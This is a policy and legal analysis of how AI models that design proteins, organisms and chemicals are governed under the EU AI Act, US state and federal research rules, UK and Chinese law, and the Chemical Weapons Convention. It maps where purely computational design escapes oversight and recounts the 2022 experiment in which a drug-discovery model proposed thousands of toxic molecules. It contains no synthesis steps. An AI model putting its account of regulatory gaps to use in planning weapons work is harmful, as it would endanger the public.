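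Qureshi and colleagues think the duties on systemic risk should apply to ESM3, because they judge that the model could make some stages of biological weapons development easier. They acknowledge that this judgment is subjective and not supported by measurements. They conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate the model meaningfully.

One number in their analysis needs correcting. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, which are the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Qureshi and colleagues cite the developers' paper for a training run of 1.07×10^24 operations on 771 billion tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and assign it to the smallest version. The figure appears to belong to the largest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

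- 1.4 billion parameters: 6 × (1.4×10^9) × (7.71×10^11) ≈ 6.5×10^21 operations
- 98 billion parameters: 6 × (98×10^9) × (7.71×10^11) ≈ 4.5×10^23 operations

The first result is too small by a factor of about 165. The second is a little under half the published figure, which is reasonable for such a rough method, especially if the developers trained the model on some data more than once. The correction matters because EvolutionaryScale lets anyone download the smallest version but offers the larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

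| Test | Smallest version, free to download | Largest version, online access only |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations (Guidelines) | No, about 6.5×10^21 by the estimate above | Yes, 1.07×10^24 |
| Generates human language (Guidelines) | No | No |
| At least a billion parameters (recital 98) | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^25 operations (presumption of high-impact capabilities) | No | No |

Qureshi and colleagues believed that even the smallest version exceeded the first compute threshold tenfold, so that it failed only the Guidelines' language requirement. The corrected figure puts the smallest version at about a fifteenth of that threshold, so it fails on compute too. Dropping the language requirement would therefore help to bring in the version behind the filters, but not the one that anybody can copy. The largest version is still at about a ninth of the 10^25 level at which the presumption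 applies.

### Why the result is still arguable

The Guidelines are only an interpretation, and the Act itself is less clear. Recital 98 suggests that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", a method that takes the training answers from the data itself instead of from human labels. All three versions of ESM3 meet the parameter count. ESM3 also does several things, such as predicting structures, describing functions and designing sequences. A lawyer could call these a wide range of distinct tasks or a single task, protein modelling. The Act does not specify whether a range of tasks within a single field is enough.

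Recital 99 supports the narrower view. Its main examples of models that can handle many distinct tasks are ones that work with text, audio, images or video, which suggests that lawmakers had chatbots and similar models in mind.

Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion concerns a model's inputs and outputs, and the annex gives biological sequences as an example. Qureshi and colleagues take this as evidence that lawmakers were thinking of biological risk. It would be strange to mention biological sequences if no model that works with them could qualify.

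But the annex helps to decide whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk, not whether a specialised model is general-purpose. Its reference to biological sequences would still make sense if lawmakers had meant large language models that can also read DNA. The Commission would first have to find that ESM3 meets the definition in Article 3(63), contrary to its own Guidelines, and ESM3's developer could challenge that finding in court. The text permits such a decision, but it is unlikely unless the Commission revises the Guidelines, which is one of several remedies that researchers have proposed.

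The research exemption is probably not the reason ESM3 falls outside these duties. EvolutionaryScale has published one version and licenses some uses commercially, so it could hardly claim that the model's sole purpose is scientific research. Even if the Commission interpreted Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as strictly as possible, ESM3's status would not change.

### American law

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Export controls and federal conditions on research funding can affect AI research, but neither imposes a general duty on developers to assess what their models can do. The closest American equivalents to Article 55 are state laws on frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones.

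California adopted its law, SB 53, in 2025. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. A company counts as a frontier developer once it begins to train such a model, so the law can apply before a product exists. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and address catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of" their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to a state emergency agency.

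A company covered by SB 53 still has to assess the risk of a frontier model that it keeps for its own researchers. California's legislature settled this in one phrase, while European lawyers have to work out the answer from definitions and recitals.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish information about their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, but it did not exempt companies' own research. This exemption depends on who does the research, whereas the EU's exemptions depend on a model's purpose and stage of development.

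Both states aimed their laws at a few very large developers. ESM3's largest version used about one percent of the computing threshold in California's law, and it is not the kind of general model the law describes. A small company like the one behind H-7 could train a molecular model and use it for years without owing either state a safety framework or a report.

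## Biology: oversight of laboratory work and of purely computational work

AI laws impose few duties on most biological AI models, so any public oversight of them must come mainly from the rules on biological research. In the United States, those rules depend largely on who funds the research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of listed agents and toxins. Outside that program, federal policy generally does not apply to privately funded research.

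### Grants as the regulatory trigger

A grant condition works like a term in a contract. The government agrees to pay for research, and the university agrees to follow certain rules and can lose the money if it breaks them. The grant, or the application for it, triggers the rules.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American life sciences research, has long regulated genetic engineering through guidelines that bind the institutions it supports. These institutions must register a biosafety committee with the agency. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with a broader policy that would also cover unmodified disease-causing agents and toxins. The draft applies to research "in laboratory settings," so it would still not cover work done entirely on a computer.

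Separate policies deal with dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The 2012 and 2014 policies covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. A list of known agents is a poor way to catch something new that a model has designed.

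### What the 2024 policy asked of computational work

In May 2024 the White House released a policy that brought dual-use research and research on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one oversight system. Most of the policy concerned laboratory experiments, but in a section on research outside its scope, the U.S. government wrote that it "encourages institutional oversight of in silico research, regardless of funding source." This advice applied to computational work, including work with AI, that could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin.

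A university that followed this advice would weigh the project's benefits and risks, decide whether it should go ahead and, if necessary, plan how to share the results and data responsibly. An institution that ignored the binding parts of the policy could lose federal funding, but the advice on computational research was voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it.

Even so, the advice addressed the risk unusually early. Under it, the institution would consider what a model could enable before the research began, whether or not anyone planned to build an organism with it.

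Institutions had almost no chance to apply the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace it, and on May 7 NIH withdrew its implementation notice.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) mainly concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research," meaning experiments that make a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. It directed agencies to end funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order does not mention AI or computational research. Reason (2025) reported that NIH stopped considering new grants for such work within two days and announced in June that it would suspend existing ones.

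The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. They dated it July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28.

### How the July 2026 policy works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the lists of agents with a definition based on risk. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research involving a biological agent that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences," such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The federal government will not fund such research.

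A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. An agency may fund it only after an outside review meant to ensure that the work is not in the prohibited category. The test is whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood." An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

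The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, applies these definitions first. Before asking for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the proposal fits either category and attest to the answer in writing. This duty continues after the award, and if the work might meet the prohibited definition at any point, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

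The institution then checks the investigator's answer. It appoints an official contact who certifies that applications are accurate, and it sets up a review entity of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. If a proposal may be risky, the review entity and the investigator analyse its risks and benefits before submission. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the review entity and the investigator must also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, which can include changes to the experiment, cybersecurity and limits on sharing information. The review entity checks at least once a year that a funded project is following its plan.

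A single body for the whole federal government, called the independent third-party review body, then reviews the project. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. The required fields of expertise include microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. AI and computational biology are not required, although the body can add other fields. The funding agencies set up the body, and it only makes recommendations to them, so it is mainly independent of the particular agency that wants to fund the project.

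Each year, the review body may also randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which investigators declare that a project is not dangerous. The policy sets no minimum. Funding agencies must separately look for risky proposals that investigators and institutions have missed.

Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. This can happen even to someone who fails to recognize and report an unexpected danger. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times the money it lost to a false claim. An employer may be held responsible for a scientist's violation.

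### The clause on computational research

The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came from computational research. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern," even if it produces a design for a new agent. An entity of concern is a country, institution or individual that the government considers a security risk. The exception therefore depends on who does the work and where, regardless of what the model or the design could do.

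The clause removes the prohibition but does not clearly remove the paperwork. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, as life sciences research. So a computational biologist who applies for a grant would probably still have to sign an attestation. But the definitions refer to research "with a biological agent," so a scientist who works only with software can truthfully answer that the work does not meet them.

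The definition of negative societal consequences includes an "information hazard," and investigators must consider informational risks when they assess a proposal. These provisions can affect a laboratory project that yields both a dangerous organism and dangerous knowledge, but the exemption leaves them with little effect on a project that yields only the knowledge.

The new policy is stricter than its predecessor on laboratory work, but it has no equivalent of the 2024 advice on dual-use models and so expects less of institutions whose researchers build design models. The loss is modest because the advice was voluntary and institutions had little time to follow it, but no other passage in federal research policy advised institutions to assess the models themselves.

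The policy replaces it with a promise that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The group has no stated members, deadline, reporting duty or power to obtain information from developers, and nothing requires a laboratory to tell the group about a new model. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described the group as an oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop the technology, which is a larger role than the policy gives it.

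If the group finds a problem, officials could still use its findings to change the clause, because the policy must be reviewed at least every four years with new technology in mind.

One argument against overseeing purely computational work is that AI-generated designs may pose no actual risk, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Another is that biologists use computers for nearly everything, so requiring review of every project that uses them would make the few worrying ones hard to spot. A narrower rule could avoid that problem, as the 2024 advice tried to do by singling out models that directly enable dangerous designs.

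### Which parts are already in force

The policy has no general starting date. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the starting date, probably because agencies had 120 days to issue guidance. The deadlines below are counted from July 20.

| Part of the policy | Status or deadline |
|---|---|
| Suspension of funded work that may be dangerous gain-of-function research | In force since 2025; continues until guidance and the review system exist |
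| Replacement of the 2024 policy | Immediate |
| Federal review body | October 18, 2026 |
| Lists of entities of concern | November 17, 2026 |
| Agency guidance for institutions | November 17, 2026, under section 4; section 1 allows until January 16, 2027 |
| Review entities and official contacts at institutions | January 16, 2027 |
| New terms in grants and contracts | January 16, 2027 |
| Interagency group on AI and biology | No deadline |

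The text gives two inconsistent deadlines for guidance. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter one. Under the notice, research does not restart when a deadline passes. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until the agency has issued its requirements and the review system is in place, after which they can go through review.

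In early December 2026, therefore, the suspension under the 2025 order still applied wherever those two conditions were unmet. The duties that depend on new grant terms were not yet due. The exemption for computational research needed no further step because such work was not prohibited.

### Three laboratories under the policy

Suppose a federally funded university laboratory uses a biological AI model to design a modified virus, then applies for money to build it. The policy covers the application. The investigator must attest to the risk, the institution must review the project if the virus might be dangerous, and the federal body must examine it before any award. The government will not fund a project in the prohibited category.

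But by then the design is finished. A refusal stops the funded construction but leaves the design file on the laboratory's computers. A risk plan might have required cybersecurity for the file, but such a plan binds the laboratory as a condition of an award, and here there is no award. The institution has only a general duty to avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security or the security of research.

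If the same laboratory does only the computation, it can produce the same file without a federal review. It could then pass the design to another group. The policy might next apply when that group applies for a grant, but a group that needs no grant won't submit an application. If the group has federal funding, the November 2026 screening policy also applies to its DNA order.

The third case is a company without federal money, such as the maker of H-7. This policy does not prevent it from designing an agent or building it. The government strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility for federal funding and contracts, but that is a weak threat to a company that relies on private investment. Other laws could still apply, including export controls and, if it works with a select agent, the rules on those agents.

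The policy counts corporations as research institutions, so a single federal life sciences grant would require the company to evaluate all its life sciences research. The company would also have to report, once a year, any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work it does with private money. A much larger competitor without such a grant could avoid these duties.

The 2025 order was also supposed to address private research. It gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous work done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. The July 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research requires new law, and it leaves the options to another working group.

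### AI-designed bacteriophages

In September 2025 researchers from the Arc Institute, a non-profit, and Stanford University published *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether AI could design the complete genome of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses when the team built them. Such viruses might one day help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

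The new policy did not exist then. If it had, the design stage would have been exempt, but Stanford would have had to evaluate the laboratory work, whoever paid for it, because the university receives federal life sciences money.

A bacteriophage counts as a "biological agent" because the definition covers microorganisms that can harm any living organism, including bacteria. Changing which hosts it infects is one of the seven outcomes. But the project would not meet the second condition, because a virus that infects only bacteria in a laboratory is very unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The investigators could sign a negative attestation and go ahead, subject to ordinary biosafety review.

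This result is sensible for bacteriophages but less reassuring as a model for how the policy would handle other AI-designed organisms. An investigator can consult decades of research on a familiar virus before judging the consequences of a change. No such research exists for a genome that has never existed before, so the attestation would rely more on predictions, perhaps from the same kind of software that designed the genome.

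### Anthropic's search of DNA databases

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

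The search would fall outside the policy's prohibition because it was computational, it looked for something that already exists in nature, and nobody was proposing to create a dangerous agent. If Anthropic receives no federal life sciences funding, it also has no duty to evaluate the work. Nothing in the announced result suggests that the search should have needed permission.

Researchers in Copenhagen objected on different grounds. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the university there, told CNN that Anthropic had reported "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team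 could not access them.

This dispute over scientific credit also bears on oversight. Outsiders can't tell how much of the search humans directed, because the records are private. A federal grant application would at least have given an agency a dated description of the aims and the names of the main participants. Investigators could have started from that, though it might not have settled who found the system first.

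The search was also too fast for an oversight system designed around human projects. A funded investigator has 24 hours to report an unexpected danger, and an institution checks a project's risk plan once a year. The agents finished in 21 hours. If their work had been risky, they could have completed it before anyone outside had a chance to intervene.

### Critics who find the policy too strict, and too loose

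Many scientists worry more about the policy's effect on laboratories. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's categories are broad and that shutting down research in them would weaken the response to outbreaks. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that an agency that wants to fund a project is poorly placed to be the only one judging it.

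The pause lends some support to the complaint about breadth. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the pause halted 40 projects, about half of them on a treatable disease that spreads slowly. It also stopped some antibody studies. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said in the report that the policy was intended to chill all infectious disease research. That effect is plausible even if unintended, since losing funding for five years could end a laboratory.

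Others wanted tighter control. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, a prominent opponent of gain-of-function research, praised the 2025 order, though Reason reported that the order divided opponents of such research. In February 2026, Redfield and Moffit argued in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* for moving final approval of risky grants from NIH to an independent commission. The July policy does not go that far, because its review body only advises the funding agency, which makes the decision. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a security board within the executive branch to review proposed funding.

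Before the policy appeared, Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, criticized the government for concentrating on federally funded research "at the proposal stage" and called for oversight of the entire research life cycle. The new duty to keep evaluating a project after the award partly meets this criticism, but it does not cover research that never needed an award or computational work done before anyone proposes to build something.

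Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long favoured stricter controls, said that the ways to implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive," in a passage reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The government prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but may fund work that "could potentially" produce one, and two careful scientists could disagree about which phrase fits an experiment. A cautious investigator might abandon a useful project, while a more confident one might sign a negative attestation, which has at most a one in four chance of being randomly audited. Agencies could reduce this disagreement by publishing guidance with worked examples. Such guidance would help less with computational research, where the wording is fairly clear and the likely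 objection is that the policy requires too little.

### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's main legal duties apply to laboratory work, whoever funds it. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who plans to make or use genetically modified microorganisms in a laboratory must first assess the risks to people and the environment. They must also notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using a site for this work. Riskier projects need their own notification, and those in the two highest of the four risk classes need the regulator's consent. The privately funded company in the third case would therefore have legal duties in Britain as soon as it planned to build its agent, but not if the design stayed on a computer. Some major funders, including the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, ask applicants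 to consider whether others could misuse their research, which can include computational work, but this oversight again depends on who funds the work.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, also applies regardless of funding. It divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or register it with the authorities. National rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover some research that involves neither people nor laboratory animals if it could create ethical risks for health or the environment. They also require a second review by outside experts for the synthesis of new species with major effects. Under these rules, an institution's ethics committee could have to review a computational design project before anyone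 builds the organism, although much would depend on how the committee judged the risk. A university in the United States could do such a project on its own with federal money, but it would probably lose that funding if a Chinese laboratory did part of the work, even if the design were harmless.

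## Chemical weapons: a ban on purposes, checked by substances and sites

The international ban on chemical weapons applies to privately funded work as fully as to government-funded work. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each must apply the ban to people and companies through its own laws. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks whether members comply.

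The ban applies to any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including new ones designed with software. Inspections cover much less, because inspectors can visit a factory and measure what it makes but can't directly measure what people intend to do with it.

### The purpose test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes." Many useful substances fit that description, including plenty of medicines at a high enough dose, so the Convention could not sensibly ban them all. Article II instead treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention," and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers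 usually call this purpose test the general purpose criterion.

The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against chemical weapons. Some military uses and law enforcement also qualify.

Suppose one of the nineteen other compounds in the hay fever project turns out to be dangerously toxic. It is a toxic chemical under Article II, but it isn't a weapon, because the company made a few grams of it while looking for a medicine. If an employee takes some to poison a colleague, the same substance becomes a chemical weapon.

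The condition on quantities lets officials check a stated purpose against how much of a chemical was made. A company that claimed to be doing early medical research would struggle to explain why it had made several tonnes. Officials can't make the same check on a design that exists only on a computer, because it has no quantity.

The Convention's definition can cover a newly designed molecule, because it applies regardless of a chemical's origin or how it was produced. After five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin, the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that it did not matter whether the toxin came from nature or a laboratory. Researchers had studied the same substance as a possible painkiller but abandoned it because it was too toxic.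 The Convention can therefore apply to a failed drug candidate decades after research on it stopped.

The Convention lists research among its permitted purposes but, unlike the EU AI Act, has no research exemption. Calling the work research therefore does not protect someone who designs a poison in order to use it.

It is less clear whether a design alone can break the ban. A structure in a file is not a chemical, but members also promise not to develop chemical weapons, and designing a molecule for a weapon looks like an early stage of development. A prosecutor would have to prove intent, probably from messages or purchases, because the file would look the same whether its author wanted a medicine or a poison. The answer could also vary between countries, because each writes its own criminal law.

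### What inspectors check

The Convention's annex on chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for "the application of verification measures," but they don't limit the ban to those chemicals. Members declare certain activities involving scheduled chemicals, the sites where these take place, and plants that make large amounts of some unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors then visit some of the sites to check whether the declarations are accurate.

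In the article on industry, the "production" of a chemical means its formation through a chemical reaction. A model that proposes a hundred thousand structures has not produced any chemicals in this sense, so its owner does not have to declare them.

The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on any schedule, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. In 2020, members added four entries to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list. There is still little public information about the properties of these substances, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers.

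| Activity | Does the Convention forbid it? | Do routine declarations and inspections cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A declared plant makes a scheduled chemical for a permitted use | No | Yes |
| A drug company's model proposes a toxic molecule, and the company files it away | No | No |
| Someone designs a molecule in order to make a weapon | Probably, as development | No |
| Someone makes a toxic chemical in order to harm people | Yes, listed or not | Only if a listed chemical or a declared site is involved |

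In the second row, nobody has done anything wrong. The security concern lies in the third and fourth rows, where the authorities have to learn of the activity in some other way, such as from police, customs officers or a colleague's report.

Under the Convention, a member can ask another to explain suspicious activity, or request an inspection of a particular site. But somebody has to suspect something first, and the OPCW's staff cannot always start an inquiry themselves. When the Director-General reported on alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, he told the members that his staff had no authority to act there on their own initiative.

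Written records can become important once an investigation begins. In January 2026 Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages from the former government's weapons programme. A design file could also be evidence, but only after something else had led investigators to the people who held it.

Fewer physical checks also make it less likely that anyone will notice a designed chemical being made. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for "restoring 241 industry inspections," which implies that the number had fallen. In October, Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

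### The 2022 experiment

The best-known example of a dangerous design that no inspector would have seen came from a company trying to warn about misuse. In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on new chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test whether their own software would propose poisons, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

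The software ran overnight and proposed about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that a large number of them were more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before" in the search for medicines.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not even to narrow down the list by computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown the threat was plausible.

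They published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022 with two co-authors, including Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, and briefed the White House science office.

The experiment was almost certainly lawful under the purpose test, since its aim was to warn governments and other researchers. It also triggered no outside review, so only the people running it decided how far it should go. The company had no product to submit and had made no chemical to declare. The record of a follow-up article, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), lists a public grant from the NIH, but American dual-use policies at the time did not cover work like this.

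They addressed their recommendations mainly to their own field. They suggested that developers check users' credentials before giving them access to models, data or code that could easily be misused. They also proposed offering drug-discovery models through an application programming interface (API), which lets users query a model without holding a copy of it. The developer could then limit what each user asks for and how much the model returns. Hendrix reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that they also wanted ethics training for science and computing students, and a code of conduct under which companies would train their staff and secure their technology. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

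### How far a design is from a weapon

Several specialists thought the alarm went beyond the evidence. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that experience in past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought it was too early to regulate the software before anyone had demonstrated that it could readily help develop a weapon.

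Nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether a chemist could make them, although the known weapons on the list suggest that the software's proposals had some basis. Someone who wanted to use one would also need the materials, equipment and practical skill to make it without being injured or caught.

In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected to the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical agents, "as if we didn't already have enough of them." This is a good point. If making an agent is the hard part, a longer list of candidates adds little danger, and governments should concentrate on the physical steps, where the Convention's inspections already operate.

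New candidates may still cause problems for defenders. Detectors commonly compare a signal with a database of known chemicals, and the OPCW's advisers expect this method to be less certain with novel threats. Elana Fertig, then a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so easily could speed up the development of lethal weapons even if the later obstacles remain.

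The sceptics' argument also depends on the physical work remaining difficult. The OPCW's advisers agree that the need for practical experience and access to materials and equipment has limited the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. They think AI can already reduce the time and expertise needed to plan a synthesis, the series of reactions that makes a chemical. But planning is only part of the work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) finds that AI so far helps people more with digital tasks than with physical ones.

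Automation could change this. Some companies already run cloud laboratories, where machines do experiments following instructions that customers send over the internet. A RAND study that the advisers cite identified 15 organisations offering such services. Chan and colleagues also describe ChemCrow, a research system that connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and a robotic platform, and planned and carried out chemical syntheses. Customers of a cloud laboratory need less practical skill, but the company can see their requests and refuse them, so these laboratories could also become a useful place for checks.

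### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had been following the relevant technology for a decade before the 2022 paper. In 2012 it noted the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals, and in 2018 it gave AI and related subjects their own section in a report to member states. It held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the paper appeared. In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from governments, universities, industry and other organisations. According to the OPCW (2025), the conference stressed giving every region access to the benefits of AI.

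A temporary working group of 15 experts then spent 2025 studying the question. In its March 2026 report, the group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" when people combine AI design with remote laboratories. Signs of misuse may increasingly appear in how people use software, which the OPCW's inspectors do not normally examine.

Half of the report's 16 recommendations concern verification and the OPCW's own readiness. Most of these are about using AI in its work, for instance to digitize declarations, spot inconsistencies in them and train inspectors. This could make existing checks faster and more accurate, but software that reads declarations can still check only what members have to declare.

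Other recommendations deal more directly with design tools. The OPCW should keep a list of companies that offer AI for planning syntheses, with particular attention to publicly available tools that do not verify their users, and inform those companies of the risks. It should also develop a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries, and monitor automated laboratories. The advisers want the OPCW to consider using AI to identify possible future threats, which could help members decide what to add to the schedules and help laboratories recognise unfamiliar chemicals.

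The recommendations would not oblige developers to do anything. The advisers write that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but think it could contribute to certification standards. In a presentation of the report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) described the group's analysis as scientific and technical, and left political decisions to the Director-General and member states. As of March 10, 2026, members could read the report, but the advisory board still had to formally adopt it and the Director-General still had to endorse it.

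Some outside experts want the OPCW to look beyond chemistry. In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, Ghionis (2025) told member states that AI could also affect why people seek chemical weapons, how they plan attacks and how they use disinformation to hide responsibility. He also worried that some applications might gradually blur the line between permitted and prohibited work. That would be a serious problem for a purpose test, which depends on members agreeing on which purposes are legitimate. He made a modest request for voluntary funding for workshops and research with groups outside government.

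### What developers of chemistry models do now

Safeguards vary widely among chemistry tools. According to the OPCW's advisers, some developers sell access through a website or an API, some install software inside a customer's company, and others publish tools that anyone can run on their own computer. Some developers do little or nothing to check who is using their tools. The advisers don't estimate how many, but they want a list of vendors partly to learn which ones already verify users or filter requests.

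The largest developers of general-purpose models are more organized. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose work includes chemical and biological risks. Its main concern here is that more capable models could make chemical weapons easier to design. The European and Californian duties to assess severe risks apply to the most capable general-purpose models, but probably not to a specialized model that only proposes molecules.

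Makers of specialised chemistry tools could borrow some safeguards from developers of biological AI models. Chan and colleagues list several that these developers have tried, including leaving sensitive data out of training, restricting access, and screening requests and results. The OPCW's advisers suggest identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities.

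Removing knowledge is harder to justify in chemistry, because drug companies need models that recognize toxic compounds. Checking users' identities doesn't make a model less useful, but it works best for models that stay on the developer's servers, because a developer who has published a model for download no longer controls who uses it.

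## New chemicals and materials: exemptions for research quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making even a gram of a toxic chemical for use as a weapon. Ordinary chemicals law depends more on quantity, and both the United States and the European Union let laboratories make small amounts of new substances without notifying regulators. That made sense when chemists invented new substances slowly. AI and robots now let a laboratory make a large number of new compounds in small quantities.

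### The American exemption

Under the research exemption in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company does not have to give the EPA the usual 90-day notice before it makes a new chemical (one not on the agency's inventory). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024) sets the conditions. A technically qualified person must use the substance or directly supervise its use. The company does not have to run new tests, but it must check the information it already has for signs of a health risk, and warn its researchers and anyone it supplies.

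A laboratory can skip even that review if its staff take the precautions suited to chemicals of unknown toxicity and it sends samples only to similar laboratories. This is reasonable, since a newly created substance rarely has any health information to review.

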